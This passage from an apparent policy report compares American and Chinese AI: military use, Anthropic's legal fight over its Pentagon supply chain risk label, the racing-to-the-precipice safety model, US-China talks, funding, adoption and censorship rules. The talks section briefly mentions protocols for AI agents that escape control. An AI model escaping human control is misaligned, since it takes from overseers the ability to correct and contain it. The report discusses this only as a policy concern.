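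Nobody can work out from public sources how much military advantage either country gets from AI. China publishes no figure for its spending on military AI, so the judgement about spending relies on American figures alone. Those are rough, because AI is part of many larger programmes. Contracts don't show whether soldiers use what the military buys, and press reports about Iran can't show how often Claude was wrong or how carefully people checked its suggestions. Both countries also keep their best cyber weapons secret.

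### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon led to the clearest test so far of whether an AI company in a democracy can refuse its government. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for mass surveillance of people in the United States or for fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a human decision. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains.

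The negotiations failed, and in February 2026 Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security and designated it a supply chain risk, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). The label lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it for defence work. The Pentagon relied on two separate laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which ruled differently.

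In August a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic, finding that its products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to prevent it from performing tasks the contract allowed.

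Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to reconsider. It argued that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad intent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also complained that Hegseth had not given it the warning and the chance to respond that Congress requires. On 20 November, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably agree to hear the case, since it had overturned rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

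The Pentagon has a serious argument. Voters elect a president, not Anthropic, to decide which lawful military operations to carry out. An army also can't depend on software that might refuse an order in the middle of a battle. But the government could have met both concerns by ending the contract and buying from one of the other three companies. The label goes further, because Anthropic also loses business with companies that work for the Pentagon.

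Anthropic has so far been able to refuse, publicly criticise the government and win in one court. Refusing has also hurt the company, and a smaller one that depended on defence contracts might have given in. If the Washington ruling stands, other companies will know that the government can punish a refusal in this way.

### Chinese companies' room to refuse

Remler argues that no Chinese company has the legal basis or political space to refuse the Communist Party. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with" the state's intelligence work. The government also tries to remove the barriers between civilian research and the armed forces under a policy called military-civil fusion, which has been a national priority since 2017. Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai's GLM models, gets much of its revenue from state-owned businesses,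 so it could lose most of its customers if it quarrelled with the government.

Even so, the PLA doesn't necessarily get whatever it wants. Remler acknowledges that practical friction slows military adoption, and the quoted part of the intelligence law doesn't obviously oblige a company to design weapons. A Chinese company could presumably assign its weaker engineers to a military project, or finish it late. Nobody has reported a public dispute like Anthropic's in China, but a company that did either would have good reason to keep quiet about it.

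The US president can also compel companies to put government orders first, under the Defense Production Act of 1950. Unlike a Chinese company, an American one can challenge such an order in an independent court and criticise it in the press. This is an advantage of a free society, but not a military one in the short run, because it lets companies withhold technology that a Chinese supplier would probably have to hand over.

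### How belief in a race adds to the danger

Scharre fears that governments will use AI systems before testing them properly if they think a rival is about to do so. Militaries already accept more accidents than most employers would. Because of schedule pressure, the programme developing the V-22 Osprey, an American tilt-rotor aircraft, carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem. In April 2000 that problem caused a crash that killed 19 people. The pressure came from a funding deadline rather than a foreign rival, so ending the competition with China wouldn't remove all the pressure to skip tests.

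Hegseth has openly accepted part of this risk. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that AI doesn't quite do what people intend.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman showed how such reasoning can lead to disaster in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of c − s wins. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

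A team gets one point if it wins safely and nothing if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e points, where e stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's strength. The leader's capability is 0.3 higher, and both have an enmity of 0.5. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a level below s − 0.3, which would give it an expected score of almost s − 0.3. If it lets the leader win, it can expect 0.5s. The leader can therefore raise its safety until the follower is indifferent between the two:

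s − 0.3 = 0.5s, so s = 0.6

The chance of disaster is then 40 percent. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the follower's enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With the same lead and an enmity of 1, safety falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70 percent. If enmity is 0.3 or less, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

In this model, mistaken beliefs alone can cause harm. If the leader thinks it is only 0.1 ahead when it is really 0.3 ahead, it will cut its safety to 0.2, and the chance of disaster doubles to 80 percent. Overestimating the follower's hostility has a similar effect. An American official who exaggerates how close China is, or how badly it wants to win, could make AI more dangerous without any change in China.

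Armstrong and colleagues also found that extra teams increase the risk. If each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range, two teams are on average a third of that range apart, but the best two of five are only a sixth apart. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are often closer to each other than to any Chinese company, so they would have a reason to hurry even if China gave up. The risk can also rise when teams know more about everyone's capabilities, because teams in a close contest then know that it is close.

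The model is too simple to predict real risks. It assumes one winner and one decision about safety, and nobody knows how to convert a lag of five months into a number like 0.3. It also treats all precautions as a disadvantage, although a company whose models are unreliable will lose customers.

### The sceptics and the case against restraint

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argues that there is little evidence of a Chinese national effort to reach superhuman AI first, and that American talk of such a race could help to bring it about. The evidence about Chinese companies has become less reassuring. According to Remler, DeepSeek's founder has devoted the company to building AI with general human-level ability, and Moonshot and Zhipu have similar aims. But these companies' aims do not show that China has a national crash programme,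 and its leaders still strongly emphasise spreading AI through the economy.

The main reply to the sceptics is that a country that slows down alone loses the lead. Vice President JD Vance has warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", and Senator Ted Cruz uses the competition with China to argue against heavier regulation, according to Lawfare. The racing model can help us judge this argument. The table uses the same two teams as before, with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5.

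| What the teams do | Winner | Chance of disaster | Leader's expected points | Follower's expected points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | Leader | 40 percent | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Only the leader takes every precaution | Follower | About 30 percent | 0.35 | 0.7 |
| Both take every precaution | Leader | None | 1 | 0.5 |

Vance is right that the leader loses if it takes every precaution alone. But a disaster becomes slightly less likely, because the follower can then win with a safety level of almost 0.7. This result depends on the follower fearing a disaster as much as the leader does. If the follower is reckless or doesn't understand the danger, the leader's restraint could make a disaster more likely.

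Both teams would do better under an agreement to take every precaution, but the follower could raise its score from 0.5 to 0.7 by cheating. The leader would therefore want a way to check that the follower was complying. If the follower's enmity were 1, it would gain nothing by signing.

The model also partly supports export controls, since a bigger lead leaves more room for safety, as Aschenbrenner argued. But controls may also make the follower more hostile. If they raised the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 and the enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety would fall from 0.6 to 0.5. Whether chip controls make the world safer therefore depends partly on how much they anger China, which is much harder to estimate than their effect on its computing power.

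### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments have made some progress in talks but have agreed on very little that either could verify. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi said humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. When Trump met Xi in South Korea in October 2025, China suggested AI as an area for cooperation, but no further discussions had followed by early May 2026, according to CNAS (2026).

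*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Trump administration held its first AI dialogue with China in September 2026, even as Trump publicly rejected new guardrails. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that he and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, had agreed on an emergency line for AI incidents. He wanted protocols for dealing with AI agents that escape control and with hackers who don't work for any state. In the same interview, reported in 信報財經新聞's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, he said that AI companies could slow down their research whenever they liked, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the race gives them no choice but to keep going.

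Xi's state visit to Washington later that month made the dialogue and the channel official. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both governments, except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where China wrote "AI". The two sides also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). But *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) quotes the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, as saying that the meeting had brought "no specific new AI developments".

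Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The racing model predicts this behaviour, but Trump has often opposed regulation for other reasons too. In November Bessent said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that it was still unclear a week later who would staff the emergency channel or what would happen after an alert.

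Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The new American limits on renting chips to Chinese companies took effect the same day. On 20 November Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

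That covers far more than the nuclear promise of 2024, but "involved" is a weak requirement. On the first day of strikes on Iran, the US military hit a target every 86 seconds on average, and an officer who glanced at each one and approved it would have counted as involved. Neither country could easily tell whether the other was keeping this broader promise, because software that recommends targets to an officer looks much the same from outside as software that chooses them itself.

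## Comparing how the two sides pay for AI and put it to use

Private money funds almost all American AI, while a mixture of company profits, private investment and public money funds Chinese AI. American spending is much higher. Many people who expect China to win know this, but they think a country gains more from using AI widely than from building the best models.

### Who pays for American AI

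A venture capital fund uses money from pension schemes, universities and wealthy families to buy shares in young companies. Its managers expect most of these companies to fail and a few to earn back the whole fund. The leading labs now raise more than such deals usually provide. OpenAI raised $40 billion in one round in March 2025, and Stanford HAI counted 28 private AI investments of more than a billion dollars that year. OpenAI still loses more than it earns, with revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026).

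The labs pay much of this money to cloud companies that rent them computers. Those companies build data centres largely with profits from advertising, software and online shopping. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. The four companies expect to spend $720 to $740 billion in the whole year. Not all of this is for AI, since Amazon's share includes warehouses.

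Executives decide on this spending, and shareholders bear the loss if it doesn't earn a return. The companies also borrow, so a slump would hurt lenders too. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the borrowing as manageable so far, although the bank isn't a neutral judge because it helps companies raise such money. The report also says that spending on AI is growing faster than revenue in both countries.

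The US government pays for little of this directly. Stanford HAI estimates that federal AI contracts and grants totalled about $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024, which is what the four companies now spend in nine days. But the government has also subsidised chip factories in the US, and it limits American investment in Chinese AI companies and decides which foreign customers may buy advanced chips.

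The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 prioritises faster innovation at the frontier, more energy and data centres, and secure supply chains. Much of the plan is about removing obstacles, such as slow permits for power projects, but it also encourages open-weight models and wider use of AI.

Stargate, a venture to build up to $500 billion of American data centres by 2029, shows how blurred the line between public and private can be. Its backers announced it at the White House in January 2025, but the money was to come from investors. They include OpenAI, the Japanese company SoftBank and MGX, which is backed by the state of Abu Dhabi, so American AI draws partly on public money from a monarchy.

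### Who pays for Chinese AI

China's central government sets goals and leaves most of the work to companies and local officials. In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI Plus" plan, which covers science, industry, public services and government. It calls for the adoption rate of smart devices, AI agents and similar products to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Phone makers could get China much of the way to these targets by adding an assistant to every new phone, even if people didn't change how they work.

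The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 continues this policy and pushes harder for self-reliance in chips and computing power. It also shifts AI research towards physical uses, with robots as a main source of growth, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026).

Local governments compete to attract companies. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud companies' electricity bills by as much as half, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China. Many cities also pay part of businesses' computing bills through vouchers. Other subsidies lower the price of using finished models.

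When local officials misjudge demand, the public bears part of the loss. Data centres in the three regions with cheap electricity ran at only 20 to 30 percent of capacity in 2025, even though the best Chinese labs were short of computing power. Many of the idle centres presumably had the wrong chips or were too far from customers.

The largest public contribution in China comes through government guidance funds. A national or local government provides part of the money and invites state-owned and private investors to add to it. The fund then buys shares in companies in industries the state wants to develop. By the end of 2021 there were more than 1,800 of these funds, with a combined target of about $1.5 trillion. By 2023 they had invested $912 billion, including $184 billion in AI companies, so their announced totals don't reliably show how much they spend.

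*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) compared government venture capital funds with private ones. The government funds spread their money over more of the country and backed companies with weaker early results, but those companies then grew faster than the ones private funds chose. Private investors often invested after the government did. Among AI companies with both kinds of funding, 71 percent got government money first, according to Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*.

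One possible explanation for the results is that officials know of promising local companies that investors in Beijing and Shanghai overlook. Another is that having a government shareholder helps a company win public contracts and permits, which would let it grow faster even if its technology were ordinary. Stanford SCCEI considers it unclear whether the gains in innovation have justified the cost.

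### DeepSeek, Moonshot and the state

China's best-known labs are private companies, though all this support has led many people to imagine a single state-run programme. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund. Moonshot is a start-up whose investors have included Alibaba, another private company. Z.ai is closer to the state because it began at Tsinghua University and sells much of its work to state-owned businesses.

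The labs also compete with companies from outside the industry. Gul gives the example of Xiaomi, which makes phones and household goods and released its first MiMo models in 2025. Within 12 months, they accounted for nearly a fifth of the text that passed through OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers choose between rival models. A central planner would have been unlikely to pay a phone maker, a food-delivery company and a hedge fund to develop competing models.

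Private owners in China still have less freedom than those in America. The founders of Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, moved to Singapore, and Meta then bought the company. Beijing barred the founders from leaving China and ordered the companies to undo the sale, according to JPMorganChase. The Chinese government let private investors take the risk of creating Manus but claimed the right to decide who could own it.

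### What the 23-to-1 ratio leaves out

Stanford HAI puts private investment in AI in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. Other measures give very different ratios.

| Measure | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in generative AI, 2025 | $163.6 billion | $1.5 billion | 111 to 1 |
| Private investment in all AI, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 23 to 1 |
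| Share of the world's AI venture capital, 2025 | 75 percent | 5 percent | 15 to 1 |
| Newly funded AI companies, 2025 | 1,953 | 161 | 12 to 1 |
| Capital spending by big cloud companies, 2025 | At least $350 billion | Less than $40 billion | About 9 to 1 |
| Private investment in all AI, 2013 to 2025 | $757.3 billion | $131.8 billion | 6 to 1 |
| AI capital spending, 2025 | $490 billion | $98 billion | 5 to 1 |

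The figures for private investment and new companies come from Stanford HAI. The venture capital shares come from the OECD and the last row from J.P. Morgan's analysts, both as cited by JPMorganChase. Luong took the figures for cloud companies from Bloomberg Intelligence, which expected the same four American companies to spend more than $400 billion in 2026. The companies' own spending guidance is now about 80 percent higher.

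Stanford HAI's measure covers deals in which outside investors put money into AI companies. It leaves out what a company spends on its own projects, so DeepSeek, which its founder's hedge fund has paid for, barely appears in it. It also leaves out shares sold on a stock exchange, such as the $619 million that the Chinese lab MiniMax raised in Hong Kong in January 2026. But the measure leaves out American money too, since Google and Meta also pay for their own models and have far more to spend than any Chinese lab.

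The most important omission for China is the guidance funds. They invested $184 billion, but over many years, so only a yearly average can be added to the figure for 2025. Stanford HAI dates the investments from 2000 to 2023, an average of about $8 billion a year. Stanford SCCEI's summary of the research places them within a single decade, which would average $18 billion a year. Adding the lower average brings China's total for 2025 to $20 billion and cuts the American advantage to 14 to 1, while the higher average brings the total to $31 billion and the advantage to 9 to 1.

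Even these corrected ratios are rough, because the funds may have invested more or less in 2025 than they do on average, and the private total may already include some of their money. KrASIA's *Beneath the bureaucracy* quotes a partner at the investment firm Lighthouse Capital as saying that state-backed investors' share of the money in yuan venture funds rose from 20 percent in 2014 to 41 percent in 2023.

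State money can't close the gap, though. To match American private investment in 2025, the Chinese government would have had to put $273 billion into AI companies that year, about one and a half times what the guidance funds invested in them over the whole period. China has since created new funds, including one of $138 billion for AI and other advanced technologies. But that fund is meant to last 20 years, so it can spend an average of only about $7 billion a year.

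Capital spending is the better guide to who can train the next model, because it pays for chips and data centres. Its ratios of 5 to 1 and 9 to 1 are also close to most estimates of the American advantage in computing power. Adding capital spending to private investment, however, can count the same computers twice. When OpenAI rents a data centre with its investors' money, the computers can appear both as investment in OpenAI and as the cloud company's capital spending.

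### The argument that the two countries are making different bets

JPMorganChase says the United States is betting that the most capable models will bring a lasting strategic advantage, while China is betting that cheap models, used throughout the economy and built into machines, will matter more. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution made a similar case to a House committee in April 2026, saying that Chinese policymakers were running "several different AI races", for efficiency, adoption and physical uses as well as for better models (Chan, 2026).

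Luong describes how China's bet could succeed. Other labs and outside programmers improve the models that Chinese labs publish, and factories can then use small versions for narrow tasks, such as spotting faulty parts. Each use produces data that nobody can collect from the internet. The data improve the next version, and more factories adopt it. Small models need few advanced chips, so export controls would do little to stop this.

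The first half of this process is clearly happening, but there is less evidence for the second. Luong's example is a Guangdong factory where AI inspection saves a million yuan (about $140,000) a year. Pictures of faulty parts will improve an inspection camera, but they won't obviously help a general-purpose model write software or prove theorems. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, complained in 2025 that China's good data were "fragmented and scattered". To overcome this, factories would have to share their data, which many would rather keep from competitors.

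It is also unclear how much of China's bet was a choice, because a country with few advanced chips has to emphasise efficiency and small models. DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about building AI with general human-level ability, and they would presumably spend more on the frontier if they could. The American government, meanwhile, included wider use of AI in its Action Plan. The two bets match each country's strengths at least as closely as they match its leaders' goals.

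### Jeffrey Ding's case for diffusion

Jeffrey Ding makes the best historical argument for China's bet, though he doubts that China is well placed to win it. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he studied three industrial revolutions to explain why some countries gained economic power over their rivals. Ding argues that the winner was the country that spread a general-purpose technology, one with uses in almost every industry, through its whole economy. A common competing explanation is that the winner dominated the most important new industry.

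Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the larger industrial power. Ding credits the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American factories. A century later Japan was ahead in consumer electronics and in important kinds of chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. Ding argues that it didn't partly because American businesses made more use of computers.

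A new technology takes decades to spread because companies have to reorganise their work around it. Its spread also depends more on large numbers of competent engineers than on a few brilliant inventors. Britain had an advantage over France in the first industrial revolution because it had more mechanics who could install, repair and adapt machines. If AI follows the same pattern, the lag between the two sides' best models matters less than how many ordinary companies can find someone to make a model work.

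In *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2023), Ding applied this idea to China. Most rankings of technological strength mix measures of invention, such as research spending and patents, with measures of how well a country spreads new technology. Ding separated the two and found that China ranked much lower on spreading technology than on inventing it. He compared China with the Soviet Union, which produced excellent science but often failed to get new methods into its factories.

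Three cases are little evidence for a general law, and the winners had other advantages, such as America's huge domestic market. Ding's findings about China also predate DeepSeek's R1 and the AI Plus plan. If his theory is right and China has overcome its old weakness, his work would support those who expect China to win.

### Business use and factory robots

The consulting firm McKinsey asks organisations around the world whether they use AI in at least one part of their work. Stanford HAI reports these percentages:

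| Region | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 61 | 82 | 90 |
| Europe | 57 | 80 | 91 |
| Greater China (with Hong Kong, Taiwan and Macau) | 48 | 75 | 88 |

China was 13 percentage points behind North America in 2023 and two behind in 2025. The narrower gap is evidence against a lasting Chinese weakness, but it doesn't show that China has moved ahead. Like a saturated benchmark, the survey reveals little more once nearly everyone answers yes, because it can't distinguish a company that has reorganised its work from one where a few people use a chatbot. In almost every business function, fewer than a tenth of organisations told McKinsey that they used AI agents on a large scale.

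Neither country stands out for the share of its people who use AI. Microsoft estimated that 28.3 percent of people in the United States used AI in late 2025, which put it 24th in the world, behind the United Arab Emirates at 64 percent and France at 44 percent. China wasn't among the top 30, so its rate was below 26.5 percent. But a survey by other researchers found that 56 percent of American adults used generative AI by early 2026. Because the two estimates for the United States differ by a factor of two, small differences between countries are weak evidence that people in one use AI more than people in another.

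China has a clear lead in factory robots. It installed 354,000 in 2025, 59 percent of the world total, compared with almost 38,500 in the United States, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Chinese manufacturers supplied 55 percent of China's new robots.

China also has far more factory workers, and The Robot Report ranks it behind the United States, Japan and South Korea in robots relative to its workforce. It puts China at 166, Japan at 446 and South Korea at 1,220 (the usual unit is robots per 10,000 employees). Robot counts are also an uncertain measure of AI, because an industrial robot is any reprogrammable arm that moves in at least three directions, and many just repeat a fixed sequence of movements. The count does show that China has many factories ready for better robot software. American companies have strengths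 in physical AI too, and Chan names Google's Waymo and Tesla as leaders in self-driving cars.

### Chinese models in worldwide use

Chinese companies have done best abroad with open-weight models. By August 2025, programmers had downloaded Chinese models from the sharing site Hugging Face more often than American ones, according to the ATOM project, which tracks open models. Late that year, seven of the ten most downloaded large models were Chinese. Programmers have also published over 100,000 adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, more than for any Western model family.

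Low prices are a large part of the appeal of Chinese models. In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost about $1.20 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, although Artificial Analysis gave both the same score. The rental company Airbnb uses Qwen for customer service because the model is fast and cheap.

Download counts are a poor measure of China's share of all AI use, because some downloaded models are never run, while a company can serve a million customers from a single download. The most downloaded model in late 2025 was a small ByteDance model that writes captions for videos. Most importantly, Hugging Face can't count the use of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, because their developers don't publish the models' parameters. OpenRouter offers both open and closed models, but its figures exclude the many large customers who buy directly from the developers.

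Luong also cites an investor's rough estimate that 80 percent of American start-ups build on Chinese models. That would be believable for start-ups that use open models, but it seems far too high for all American start-ups. So China leads in open models, but nobody has shown that it leads in AI use overall.

Chinese models also help American companies adopt AI. A business in Chicago can use Claude for difficult work and a free Qwen model for simple work. Chinese businesses have less choice because China blocks American models.

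### Revenue

American labs earn far more from their models than Chinese labs do. Early in 2026, OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent income scaled up to a full year) was $25 billion and Anthropic's was $19 billion, according to Stanford HAI. The Chinese lab Z.ai's was $53 million. By the end of November, OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached about $50 billion, Fortune reported in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026).

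Z.ai is a small lab, so its figure doesn't represent China as a whole. Alibaba and ByteDance have much larger businesses, and Alibaba aims for $100 billion a year in AI revenue within five years. Revenue is also a poor measure of use when prices differ so much. A Chinese lab that sells the same amount of text as a Western lab at a quarter of the price earns a quarter as much, and it may earn nothing when customers run its open-weight model on their own computers.

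Revenue also doesn't show how much people benefit. Economists asked Americans how much they would want to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The answers implied it was worth $172 billion a year to users in the United States, much more than the industry earned from them. People who use a free Chinese model get a similar benefit, which doesn't appear in any company's accounts.

Revenue helps a lab pay for the chips its next model needs. High revenue also persuades investors to cover a lab's losses, while a Chinese lab with low prices depends on a rich parent company, patient investors or the state. Some Chinese labs have recently shifted towards closed models and higher prices, which should raise their revenue but may slow the spread of their models abroad.

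### When a lead in capability could outweigh wider use

Suppose AI raises output by g percent wherever people use it well, and that they use it well in a share a of the economy. The country's gain is then

G = a × g

If China uses AI well in 60 percent of its economy and the United States in 40 percent, American models must be worth one and a half times as much to their users for the two countries to gain equally. If Chinese models lag by six months, the value of the best models would have to grow by half every six months, or more than double each year, to offset the difference in use.

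The United States could gain more from AI despite using it less widely if value grew as fast as the length of the tasks that models can complete. If that length doubles every seven months, a six-month lead makes AI 1.8 times as valuable. If value grows by only 20 percent a year, the same lead makes AI 1.1 times as valuable, and China gains more. The growth rate probably differs between kinds of work. A slightly better model does little for a customer service desk, but it could help a laboratory solve a problem it otherwise couldn't.

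The 60 and 40 percent figures are hypothetical, and the available surveys don't show China so far ahead. If the two countries use AI equally widely, even a small lead in capability favours the United States. Use also can't exceed 100 percent of an economy, whereas capability has no such limit, so a country that already uses AI well in 40 percent of its economy can fall behind in use by a factor of 2.5 at most.

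Better models may also spread faster. Aschenbrenner expects AI systems that companies could use much like remote employees, without changing their software or habits much. Weaker models would require more reorganisation, so the country with the best models could also lead in using AI. Ding's history is evidence against this, since new technologies have nearly always taken longer to spread than their inventors expected. But an AI agent that writes software can already do some of the work of its own installation, which none of those earlier technologies could.

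The case for capability is strongest if AI comes to do most AI research, because a lab with better models could then improve them faster and extend its lead. Chan told the committee that the United States would have "the decisive advantage" if computing power and the pursuit of human-level AI were all that mattered, but he doesn't think they are. China could also copy part of any American breakthrough, as it has done before, unless the breakthrough made American models much harder to imitate.

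## Comparing rights, censorship and surveillance

China requires AI companies to ensure that the content their services generate for the public upholds the state's political values. The US Constitution largely forbids American governments to impose such a requirement, and the European Union's AI Act doesn't contain one. The popular contrast between China and the West is therefore accurate on speech. It is less accurate on consumer protection, where some Chinese rules are stricter than US federal law, and on face recognition, which police use in Britain and the United States as well as in China.

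### Rules for Chinese developers

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) have applied to public chatbots since August 2023. Article 4 requires companies to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and bans content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. Companies must obtain their training data lawfully. If they discover illegal output, they must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. They must also report customers who use the service for illegal activities.

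A company whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The rules call this a filing, but *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, by the political scientists Pan and Xu, describes it as government approval. The requirement hasn't kept many companies out of the market. By November 2025, 611 AI services and 306 apps had completed the process, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

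Article 2 exempts research and internal use. A Chinese laboratory can therefore build and study an uncensored model, as long as it doesn't offer the model to the Chinese public.

A national standard quantifies these general duties. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) took effect that November and lists 31 risks, starting with incitement to subvert state power. It recommends three tests of a model's answers.

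| Questions in the test | Minimum number | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that could provoke any of the 31 risks | 1,000 | At least 90 percent of answers contain none of them |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | The model refuses at least 95 percent |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | The model refuses at most 5 percent |

The limit on wrong refusals stops a company from passing by blocking every mention of politics. The questions a model should answer include some on China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". But the standard contains no official list of questions, so two models can both pass while censoring different things.

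The standard also affects training. Companies may not use a data source if more than 5 percent of a sample is illegal or "unhealthy", and they should keep a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and update it every week. DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's cloud business helped draft the document, alongside a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. CSET, which translated it, doubts that officials can enforce the stricter parts when companies compete so hard and release models so quickly.

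Since September 2025, companies have also had to put visible labels and hidden markers on many kinds of AI-made content. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has penalised the apps Jianying and Jimeng AI for breaking these rules. In May 2026 the government added a framework for AI agents. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* reports that agents in fields such as healthcare will face mandatory standards, filing and product recalls, while low-risk fields will regulate themselves.

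China still has no general AI law. The national legislature put one on its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but no official draft has appeared, according to The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*.

### Rules for American and European developers

The First Amendment to the US Constitution prevents the government from ordering a publisher to print or drop a political opinion. Courts haven't settled how far it protects what a model writes. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother's lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide to proceed, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. Three months later a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI-made election material on free-speech grounds.

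The US government can still influence content through what it buys. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The order doesn't control what companies offer the public, but a company seeking federal contracts may not want to maintain two versions of its model.

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) notes that Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute. Many of the binding rules therefore come from the states. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Mills puts the maximum penalty at $1 million. Trump moved to curb state AI rules in December 2025, Scientific American reported.

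At the federal level, developers have mostly made promises. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

Members of Congress have also put forward three major proposals, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the news site Transformer, compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before an advanced model is released. That would bring American procedure closer to China's, although approval would be based on danger rather than politics.

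The EU's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI since February 2025, including harmful social scoring, scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and reading employees' emotions except for medical or safety reasons. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them, follow a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data.

The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose a "systemic risk", so their developers must also test them for dangers, reduce those dangers, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But European governments have delayed the duties for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, until December 2027 or August 2028.

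### Where China protects users more strictly

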